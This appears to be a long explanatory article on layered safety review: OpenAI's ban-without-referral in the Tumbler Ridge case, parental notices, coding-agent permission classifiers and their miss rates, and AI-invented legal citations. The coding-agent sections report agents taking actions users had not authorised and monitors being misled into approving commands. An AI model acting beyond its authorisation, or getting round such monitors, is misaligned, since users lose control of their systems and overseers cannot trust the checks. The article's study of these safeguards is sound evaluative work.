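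This is serial review with a higher threshold for each more serious action. A mistaken flag wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time and a mistaken ban takes away someone's account, but a mistaken referral may bring armed police to a person's home, so it makes sense to require more evidence for a referral than for a ban. As a result, OpenAI considers some users dangerous enough to ban but tells nobody else about them. OpenAI says it handles most enforcement this way, including most bans for violence.

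### The ban, the shooting and the second account

OpenAI gave its version of the Tumbler Ridge case in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026, two days after a meeting with him and other ministers. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

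On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old shooter killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local school, before killing herself. She injured around two dozen others (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). After her name became public, OpenAI discovered a second ChatGPT account she had used and passed it to the police.

In the letter, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had changed its referral criteria to allow that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the account if it discovered it today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in the automated systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town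 for not alerting the police.

### What the plaintiffs allege

The parents of a critically wounded girl filed the first lawsuit against OpenAI in British Columbia in March, claiming that the company had specific knowledge of the shooter's plans (Fortune, 2026). The families of seven victims sued in a federal court in San Francisco in April, and thirty people who had been at the school, including students and teachers, also sued on 2 September. British Columbia filed its own suit in California on 21 September. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's assertion that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's federal police force, "could have prevented the tragedy".

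The main factual dispute is over what OpenAI's staff advised. The plaintiffs allege that the company's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP. British Columbia also alleges that OpenAI's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

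The plaintiffs also allege motives. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the April plaintiffs claim that a report to the police would have exposed how many conversations about violence take place on ChatGPT and endangered OpenAI's initial public offering. The September plaintiffs blame Chris Lehane's team, which handles public relations and political contacts. One of them makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that a party believes something but does not assert it from first-hand knowledge.

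Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original referral decision. He told Bond that the investigators report to him and that political and public relations considerations play no role. It is unclear from the statement Bond quotes whether the investigators recommended a referral.

OpenAI is trying to end the American cases before trial. In September, its lawyers argued that any legal action belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). By then, the province's premier, David Eby, had accused the company of walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had also refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI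 refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

On 7 December OpenAI argued that it had no legal duty to warn the police. A few days earlier, a federal judge had refused to keep the conversations fully sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The conversations may show what information the reviewers had, but evidence of what they advised would have to come from OpenAI's internal records or from testimony.

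### Where the chain failed

The classifier flagged the account in June 2025, about eight months before the attack. The people who read the conversations agreed that the user had broken the rules, so a more accurate classifier would have made no difference at that point.

According to OpenAI, the reviewers decided whether to refer the case to the police by looking for planning that was both credible and imminent. The attack was still eight months away, so they could have applied the imminence requirement correctly and still sent nothing to the police. Requiring imminence limits referrals and reserves the police for cases where delay is most dangerous, but it works badly when someone plans an attack over months.

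If the plaintiffs are right, the reviewers recognised the danger and someone with more authority overruled them. New criteria would then help little unless OpenAI also changed who makes the decision. Both accounts may also be partly true. Investigators could have recommended a referral that colleagues rejected because the case fell short of the written threshold. That would fit both the allegation about the recommendation and Kwon's denial that politics played a part.

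O'Leary's assurance that OpenAI would now refer the account is weak evidence that the new criteria are better. She gave it after everyone knew what the user had done, and almost any loosening of the criteria could be made to cover one known case. In a fairer test, reviewers who did not know the outcomes would apply the new criteria to this user's file mixed with those of other banned users. The criteria would be more discerning if the reviewers referred this account and few others, but merely looser if they referred half the files.

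OpenAI probably loosened its referral criteria before the attack. O'Leary wrote only 16 days after the shooting that the company had started working with experts on the criteria "several months ago", although her letter does not give an exact date for the change. If the change did come first, OpenAI already had rules under which it would have referred the account, but nobody applied them to accounts it had banned under the old ones. Neither the letter nor the April statement mentions a review of earlier bans. Such a review would take far less work than scanning new traffic, since reviewers have already picked out these accounts.

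The ban also failed, because the shooter opened a new account and OpenAI's system for spotting returning banned users missed it. A ban can leave OpenAI knowing less about someone it has judged dangerous. The company no longer sees that person's conversations, and if they return unrecognised, reviewers see a new user without a history.

In its December filing, OpenAI defended ChatGPT's behaviour by saying that the model had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, Bot Mutiny reports. Some of the disputed conversations followed updates in the autumn of 2025, so they must have come after the ban. The refusals may well have withheld dangerous information, but so many refusals also mean that one person kept asking. The total is less useful for judging the review process than how many refusals came from the second account and whether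 any of them led to a flag.

On 30 October, OpenAI announced measures that take repeated behaviour into account (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone appears fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. This could help with persistent users, but only if OpenAI can link a new account to the old one or the pattern builds up again on the new account.

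A calculation with invented numbers shows why the weakest step matters most. Suppose that 100 ChatGPT users will each attack someone unless the police intervene. The classifiers flag 90 of them, and reviewers recognise the danger in 80% of those, or 72. OpenAI refers a quarter of the 72 to the police, who prevent half of those 18 attacks, or 9. A better classifier that flagged 99 of the 100 users would raise the number of attacks prevented only to about 10. Referring three quarters of the recognised cases would raise it to 27, but would also report more people who were never going to attack anyone, and the calculation doesn't count them.

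The last step in that chain is also the least certain in the real case. British Columbia claims that a call to the police could have prevented the shooting. That is possible, but it depends on what the police would have found in June 2025, what powers they would have had to act, and whether any action would still have had an effect eight months later.

### Self-harm and notices to parents

OpenAI handles the risk of suicide differently. In 2025 it said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, so any warning has to go to someone else, such as a parent.

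The best-known lawsuit over this concerns Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. In a complaint filed in August 2025, his parents allege that OpenAI's moderation system scored his messages for self-harm and recorded the scores, but that no intervention followed. OpenAI has denied the allegations, according to *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT*. If the parents are right, the safeguards failed at an earlier step than in the Tumbler Ridge case, where a flag led people to read the conversations and ban the account. Raine's scores would have triggered no action, so the classifier could not have reduced harm, however accurate it was.

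In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls, which let parents link their account to their teenager's. If the automated system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parent by email, text message or push notification. Parents cannot read the conversations and receive only the information that OpenAI considers necessary to support the teenager's safety. This protects the teenager's privacy but gives the parent little information for judging how serious the situation is.

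The notices now cover more than suicide. In July 2026, OpenAI extended them to linked accounts that it closes over violent threats or acts of violence (*Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, 2026), and in August it announced notices about eating disorders. In the July post, Vidhya Ramalingam of Moonshot, an organisation that works to prevent online violence and that OpenAI consulted, calls a notice to parents "a critical first step". A notice fills part of the gap between a silent ban and a call to the police. OpenAI did not yet have this option in June 2025.

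An outside test suggests that alerts to parents often fail to arrive. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which Common Sense Media's research arm updated in October 2026, describes trials on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent account received an alert. Parent accounts received alerts only about accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The institute concludes that the alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a teenager's words are.

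If there were 13 new accounts and each had a 20% chance of triggering an alert, none would trigger one about one time in 18. The true alert rate for new accounts is probably below one in five, but the sample is small and the rate need not be zero. A parent who links an account today still cannot take the absence of alerts as a sign that all is well.

It is also unclear which safeguard failed. The classifier may not have flagged the conversations, or reviewers may have read them and dismissed them, perhaps because a new account that starts by discussing suicide looks like a test. Requiring an account to have some history before alerting parents would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right unless OpenAI publishes how many flags its reviewers dismiss.

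The notice reaches only parents who have linked an account. If a teenager registers as an adult, the notice also depends on OpenAI's age prediction. The institute's test accounts registered as adults never switched to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13. OpenAI said on 30 October, after the test, that it had strengthened age prediction. In April, the company announced that adult users would soon be able to name a trusted contact to receive such notices.

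### Whether to call the police more often

British Columbia is pressing hardest for a lower threshold. The Government of British Columbia (2026) called for Canada-wide standards with clear reporting thresholds for "serious safety concerns or credible risks". That wording does not require an imminent risk, so a rule based on it could have covered the account in June 2025. When the province announced that it would take legal action, Sharma cited "serious concerns" about the failure to notify the police after OpenAI's systems had flagged threats (Government of British Columbia, 2026).

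Tim Marple is more concerned with who sets the threshold. He worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now co-directs Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that studies AI risks. He told Bond that the only people examining safety systems "are the same people who make money from it", and he favours a legal requirement to report violent threats. The case for one would be especially strong if the plaintiffs proved that executives overruled their own investigators. A legal duty would give the company less discretion, but someone would still have to judge which threats are real.

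The main arguments against more referrals predate the shooting. In August 2025 OpenAI mentioned in a long post on mental health that it might report threats against others to the police. Al-Sibai collected the angry objections in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Charles McGuinness, an AI developer and blogger, pointed to technology companies' history of cooperating with American surveillance programmes. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, worried about lawyers who have to write about crimes when they use AI to work on criminal cases. Others feared that governments or the public would push for reporting to expand beyond its original purpose.

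Many readers also objected that armed police can make a mental health crisis worse. This can happen even when a flag is correct, because someone who poses a real danger to others may be more likely to cause harm or be harmed once the police arrive. Al-Sibai also raised the risk of malicious false reports, in which someone poses as another person and makes threats to get the police sent to that person's home. Even a careful reviewer could miss this, since the message would contain a genuine threat and only the identity would be false.

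Ari Cohn of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, saw police reporting as the predictable result of lawsuits and press campaigns against OpenAI. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits add to that pressure. If a company can face dozens of lawsuits for failing to report one user to police, and few or none for mistaken reports, it has a financial reason to report too much.

Some privacy advocates do not accept that safety and privacy must conflict. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* notes that others have used child safety to weaken privacy protections, but calls the idea that the two must conflict incomplete. Notices that tell parents only what they need to know are one attempt to provide some of both.

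OpenAI's position has changed. In 2025 Altman wanted conversations with ChatGPT to have the kind of privacy that people have with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. In December 2026 the company told the court that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. This argument may succeed, since a chatbot company does not have the professional relationship with its users that a therapist has with patients. But OpenAI has sought a therapist's confidentiality while rejecting the duty that limits it. The company's current criteria still go further than the duty it describes, because they do not require a user to name a target.

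The disagreement is over how many harmless people OpenAI would report to the police for each attacker it caught if it lowered its threshold, and nobody outside the company has that number. Because attackers are so rare, the number could be high even if the process were careful. The same person could reasonably support a lower threshold if the ratio were five to one and oppose it if the ratio were five thousand to one.

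### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI said that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, and that these were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company's post gives no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country or agency, and no count of arrests or charges. The post also omits how many users or conversations the referrals came from.

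OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users in September, so 200 referrals would be roughly one for every five million of them. Referrals are clearly rare, but that ratio cannot show whether they are too rare. An increase from one quarter to the next would be equally hard to interpret, because it could come from more users, more violence, better detection or a lower threshold.

The value of the 200 referrals depends on how many of the people referred were going to attack someone. If half were, the referrals could have prevented about 100 attacks. If only one in a hundred was, they could have prevented at most two and drawn police attention to 198 other people. The number of arrests would help narrow this down, but an arrest does not prove that the person would have attacked anyone. Even full information about the 200 would not show how many dangerous users OpenAI had banned without a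 referral or had never flagged.

OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill a family member and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI about the farmer, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. He spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag. If those days were continuous, he was arrested around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the third quarter began, and his case is not one of the 200.

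The example is also disputed. The man's lawyer denies that his client is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies matter because a message can read very differently depending on whether the user raised a subject or was answering a question about it. OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to judge a flag in the context of the whole exchange. If the lawyer is right, the police and the court had less context than the reviewers did, even though a mistake at that stage would have had much more serious consequences.

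OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 that will cover July to December 2026, with updates every six months. The company says the report will include anonymised examples and data on how well its safeguards work, but it has not committed to publishing numbers of bans or referrals by country. The most useful figures would track cases from flags and reviews to bans, referrals and what the police found. OpenAI could also report how many people who later carried out attacks had accounts that it had reviewed but not referred. That count, which would include the Tumbler Ridge case, would be the closest the company could come to a miss rate.

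## Coding agents: approval by the user compared with approval by a classifier

Coding agents are AI systems that write software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. The dangers a reviewer misses are easier to count with coding agents than with ChatGPT users, because a researcher can plant a dangerous command and record whether the reviewer stops it. OpenAI cannot count the dangerous ChatGPT users its reviewers missed, because nobody has labelled the cases they passed over.

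The older safeguard on these agents is approval by the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, at the start of 2026 the company's agent, Claude Code, asked for approval by default before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Because the user decides before the command runs, rejecting a harmful one prevents the harm. The drawback is that users have to answer many requests. During 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon all gave users the option of letting a model answer most of them.

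### How users answer permission prompts

Users approve nearly every action that coding agents ask them about. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97% that August. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that during one week of command-line sessions, Amazon's agent Kiro asked permission before 15.8% of its actions, and users approved 97.1% of the requests. Anthropic attributes this pattern to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to prompts after answering many of them.

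The approval rate alone cannot prove this, since most commands may be harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of plans, in which Claude describes what it intends to do before it starts, but only 3% of individual prompts, so they do push back on some things. However, people may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, and disliked designs are probably much more common than dangerous commands.

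Better evidence comes from how many users turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, as did 13.4% of the Kiro sessions. By June, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can delete files or send data as easily as the shell can. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command that began with "python". A classifier replaces very little human review for these users.

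### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026. Actions that only read or search files run without a check. Edits to files inside the project also run without one, because users can inspect and undo them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of each file. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, which at launch was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

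The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions. Anthropic deliberately withholds Claude's explanations by removing its messages and reasoning, because Claude might otherwise persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. Anthropic also removes the results of Claude's earlier actions, which keeps out hostile text from files and web pages but deprives the classifier of facts it may need. When Anthropic included Claude's messages and these results in a test, the classifier did worse on actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

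Suppose a user types "cancel my job" and Claude searches the jobs on a shared computing cluster, picks the one with the closest name and proposes to cancel it. The classifier receives the user's three words and a command with a job number that the user never mentioned. This isn't enough to determine whether Claude found the number in a list or made it up. Under the classifier's instructions, anything the agent chose by itself is unauthorised until the user agrees, so the classifier should block the command.

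The classifier decides in up to two stages, in a cascade like the one Anthropic uses against requests for weapons information. The first stage gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. If the second stage blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns control to the user, or stops if it is running without a user to ask.

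### The March results

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real "overeager" actions in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate, real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
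| Miss rate, synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

As usual in serial review, the second stage reduces false positives but increases misses. Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage would wrongly flag about 850, and the second would release about 810 of those. The second stage also released about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first had caught.

The 17% is a rough figure because it is based on 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee had rejected the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, and a classifier may well find those harder to catch too.

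In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, when one user asked Claude to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier classed this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. In March Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skip permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action.

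If dangerous actions are rare, most blocks may be mistaken even at a false positive rate of 0.4%. Claude usually responds to a block by trying another approach, without interrupting the user, so a false positive here does far less harm than a mistaken ban or police referral.

### One planted command for each of 1,053 testers

In August, Anthropic published a direct comparison between people and auto mode. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

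The number of testers was therefore 1,053, and each saw one planted command. They rejected 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers rejected 6 that auto mode allowed. These figures imply that both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
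|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both checks in parallel would have caught 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The commands that auto mode missed were probably less obvious, so human review was least useful for the commands that most needed a second check.

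Testers rejected about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. If the vendor did not assign the timing at random, the later group may have included more people who clicked through quickly. Fatigue also cannot explain why testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session. Perhaps they did not understand the commands or did not expect any danger.

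The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users, because they were working on someone else's project in an environment where a destructive command might have seemed harmless. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. The experiment measured only misses, so a reviewer who rejected every command would have scored 100%. It also used clearly dangerous commands, so it did not test the questions of consent that caused most of auto mode's errors in March.

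The comparison comes from Anthropic, which makes auto mode and published the results a week before making it the default on several plans. An outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, but this does not make the choice of commands independent. Still, real users would have to stop more than six times as many dangerous commands as these testers did to match auto mode. For commands that almost nobody would want to run, auto mode probably does stop more than users would, even if the reported size of the gap is wrong. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

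Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to data use. A model then graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode.

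This comes closer to measuring outcomes than the planted commands do, but users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, harmful sessions would have been more common in auto mode overall, despite the lower percentage.

### Fewer questions in Codex and Kiro

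OpenAI's agent, Codex, asks for approval less often because it works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment. By default it can read files, edit the project and run local commands there, but it needs approval for anything outside, such as using the network. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced Auto-review, in which a separate agent reviews these requests in place of the user. OpenAI's documentation describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the limits of the sandbox stay the same.

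Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them within the sandbox and sent 720 to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, it would have stopped 720 times instead of three, or 240 times as often. OpenAI estimates that Auto-review generally reduces stops about 200-fold.

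OpenAI found that Auto-review approved about 99% of requests that users had themselves approved. This suggests that Auto-review rarely blocks actions users would allow, but it isn't evidence of safety, because people approve nearly everything and a reviewer that allowed every request would score 100%. In a separate test, Auto-review missed about 10% of synthetic overeager actions. OpenAI also warns that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands and that it never examines what Codex does inside the sandbox.

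Amazon's version for Kiro, announced in November, uses a model from Anthropic that can approve an action, block it or, unlike Auto-review, refer uncertain cases to the user. In a week of use inside Amazon, fixed rules handled about 70% of actions and the model reviewed the rest. It referred about 2% of those to the user and blocked fewer than 1%, according to Giri and Raina. The model therefore referred roughly six of every 1,000 actions to the user, in addition to any that the user's own rules required the user to approve. Like Microsoft's abuse monitoring, Kiro mostly reserves human review for uncertain cases.

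### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 tasks soon after its launch. The tasks involved deleting old branches (separate lines of work on the code), cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The user's general purpose was clear, but the exact target often was not. In one task, the user says only that a stale job for a certain ticket "could use attention", and other jobs on the system have similar names. For each task, the researchers had a list of the objects Claude was allowed to change.

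Claude attempted 253 changes, of which 142 affected something outside the permitted list. Auto mode caught 27 of these and missed 115 (81%).

Part of the difference from Anthropic's results arises because auto mode does not send file edits inside the project to the classifier. These edits accounted for 51 of the 115 misses. The researchers had stored the records of jobs and stored objects in project files, and when Claude could not find the usual command for deleting an object, it edited the record instead. The number of such misses depends on how they built the test, but the assumption that project edits are easy to undo is weaker when a file controls a live system. Of the 91 actions the classifier checked that were not permitted, it missed 64 (70%). It also wrongly blocked 32% of the permitted actions it checked.

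The tasks were also harder than those in the August comparison. A command to wipe a disk is alarming whatever the user asked for, but a command to cancel a job looks the same whether the job belongs to the user or to a colleague. Ji and colleagues warn that their result is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. For the same reason, it is not comparable with the 11% that auto mode missed in August. Anthropic had also strengthened the classifier by then.

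The most important reason emerged in a later test, where 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, the test's answer key might allow Claude to delete only the user's own files when the request did not mention ownership. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Alibaba's Qwen Code. The built-in checkers missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions in Claude Code, 78 of 84 in Codex and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code. None of the three blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

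Ji and colleagues say they assigned labels by mechanically applying the limits stated in each request. The later finding suggests that many of the labels depended on unstated limits. If so, much of the 81% measures how often the classifier failed to guess those limits, and a better classifier might not do much better.

To test this, Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and part of the system the agent could touch. They then gave the checkers the same recorded actions again.

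| Agent | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which changing the threshold cannot achieve. The agents also behaved better, attempting no forbidden actions in 384 runs when the researchers reran the complete tasks with the added sentence. These are best-case results, because the researchers took the sentences from the answer key and a real user would probably leave something out. The numbers for Claude Code are also unstable. In three rounds with the original requests, its checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions.

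When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checker with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but this did not solve the problem. The new model refused to give a verdict on any case that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On 224 permitted actions from another test, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Neither study tested human reviewers on these requests. Users know what they meant by "my old jobs", and this may be their greatest advantage over a classifier. The August experiment could not measure this advantage because the testers were working on someone else's project and saw commands that were dangerous whatever the user meant. So auto mode's clear win there is little evidence of who would do better when the danger comes from a misunderstanding.

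### When the command hides its effects

Sometimes neither a person nor a classifier can tell from the text of a command whether it is safe to run. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which runs a project's own cleanup instructions. Those instructions might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

Their alternative, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's environment and runs the command there with the network switched off. It then gives a model a short report of what the command did, such as which files it changed. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them and otherwise restores the snapshot. Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code, using the same models. On 682 tasks that could lead to harm, the share that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. On 102 tasks with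 the harmful behaviour hidden inside a tool, it fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Both versions used models from companies other than Anthropic, so the figures for auto mode may not match those for the product Anthropic sells.

The researchers also tested whether plausible predictions of a command's effects would work as well as observing them. In a version of Caper outside Claude Code, a model predicted what each command would do by reading it and the files it referred to. The predictions reduced harm about as much as the observed effects did, but they led the approver to block 61.8% of the harmless versions of the same tasks, compared with 1.0% when it had observed effects. This supports giving reviewers accurate evidence instead of a convincing explanation, although the reviewer was a model and people might respond differently. Caper cannot undo effects outside its environment, such as a message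 already sent, so it has to keep the network off.

### What people still decide

By December, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* described auto mode as the default for interactive sessions in the latest version of Claude Code. Users still approve or reject plans, and they can write rules that require a prompt before particular actions, such as publishing code. They also take over when the classifier repeatedly blocks actions. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, so the user has to run these personally or leave auto mode. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

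This moves much of the user's work to before the agent acts. A person who reviews a plan can correct a misunderstanding once, instead of looking for it in dozens of commands. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that stating the limits at this point would help both the agent and the classifier. The high rejection rate for plans is encouraging because it suggests that many people read them. But a plan may be too general to show that Claude will delete a colleague's files, and rejecting a plan for its design doesn't prove that the user would have noticed a danger.

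According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode encourages Claude to keep going without stopping for clarifying questions, although Claude still asks when the user's instructions explicitly call for it. Skipping these questions saves time when the request is clear, but when it is vague, the user's answer could supply the information that the classifier lacks.

Fewer prompts might also make people more careful with the ones that remain. The August experiment offers limited support for this, because testers did better early in a session but even then approved most of the dangerous commands. The remaining prompts also differ from ordinary ones, because someone who takes over after three blocks sees actions that a classifier has already flagged as unsafe, sometimes with its reasons. That warning may lead the user to look more closely, or an irritated user may approve the action to get the work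 moving again. The approval rates and the results with planted commands don't show which is more common, because both were measured on users answering ordinary prompts.

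## Professionals who check AI drafts: court filings and a randomised trial

Users of coding agents answer so many small prompts that they tend to stop reading them. A professional who signs a document drafted by a language model should have a better chance of catching mistakes, because they have only one document to check, often have days to check it, and have a duty to get it right. When this kind of review fails in court, the failure is unusually public, because lawyers are responsible for the filings they sign and anyone can look up whether the cited cases exist.

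### Invented cases in court filings

Language models sometimes make up facts, which researchers call hallucination. In legal work, the best-known example is a citation to a case that does not exist. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, recounts how Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", and appeals courts now quote the line to other lawyers.

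Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting such decisions in April 2025. His database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, as Robert reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks says more than 800, over a third, involve licensed lawyers. About two thirds of the cases are American, partly because American court records are easier to search. In Britain, a barrister's tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

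Penalties for lawyers vary. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge removed a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs over fictitious citations and holdings in three filings. In England, two High Court judges called a senior crown prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" after she cited an imaginary precedent. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the Guardian, which understands that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search. A firm's rules on drafting tools could easily fail to cover AI answers in search results.

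The number of cases seems to be falling. The database has 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. But some of the fall may disappear as he finds more decisions, because the most recent quarters have had the least time for their cases to be found. Vaquill (2026), a legal technology vendor, found 2,184 cases in the database on 10 October. Six weeks later, the database had 2,217 from before October alone (2,334 − 117), so Charlotin must have added at least 33 older decisions.

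### One brief, from false quotations to a fine

In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a brief filed by a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The brief cited real decisions but attributed nonexistent quotations to them. After learning of the problem, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. It did not sanction his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

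Looking up the case names would have revealed nothing wrong, because the cases were real. The lawyer needed to compare each decision with the brief, and he failed to do this properly even after he knew the brief was unreliable. He chaired an AI subcommittee, so he is unlikely to have been ignorant of the risk. He more likely wanted to avoid the effort, since deleting punctuation takes seconds and rereading the cases could take a day.

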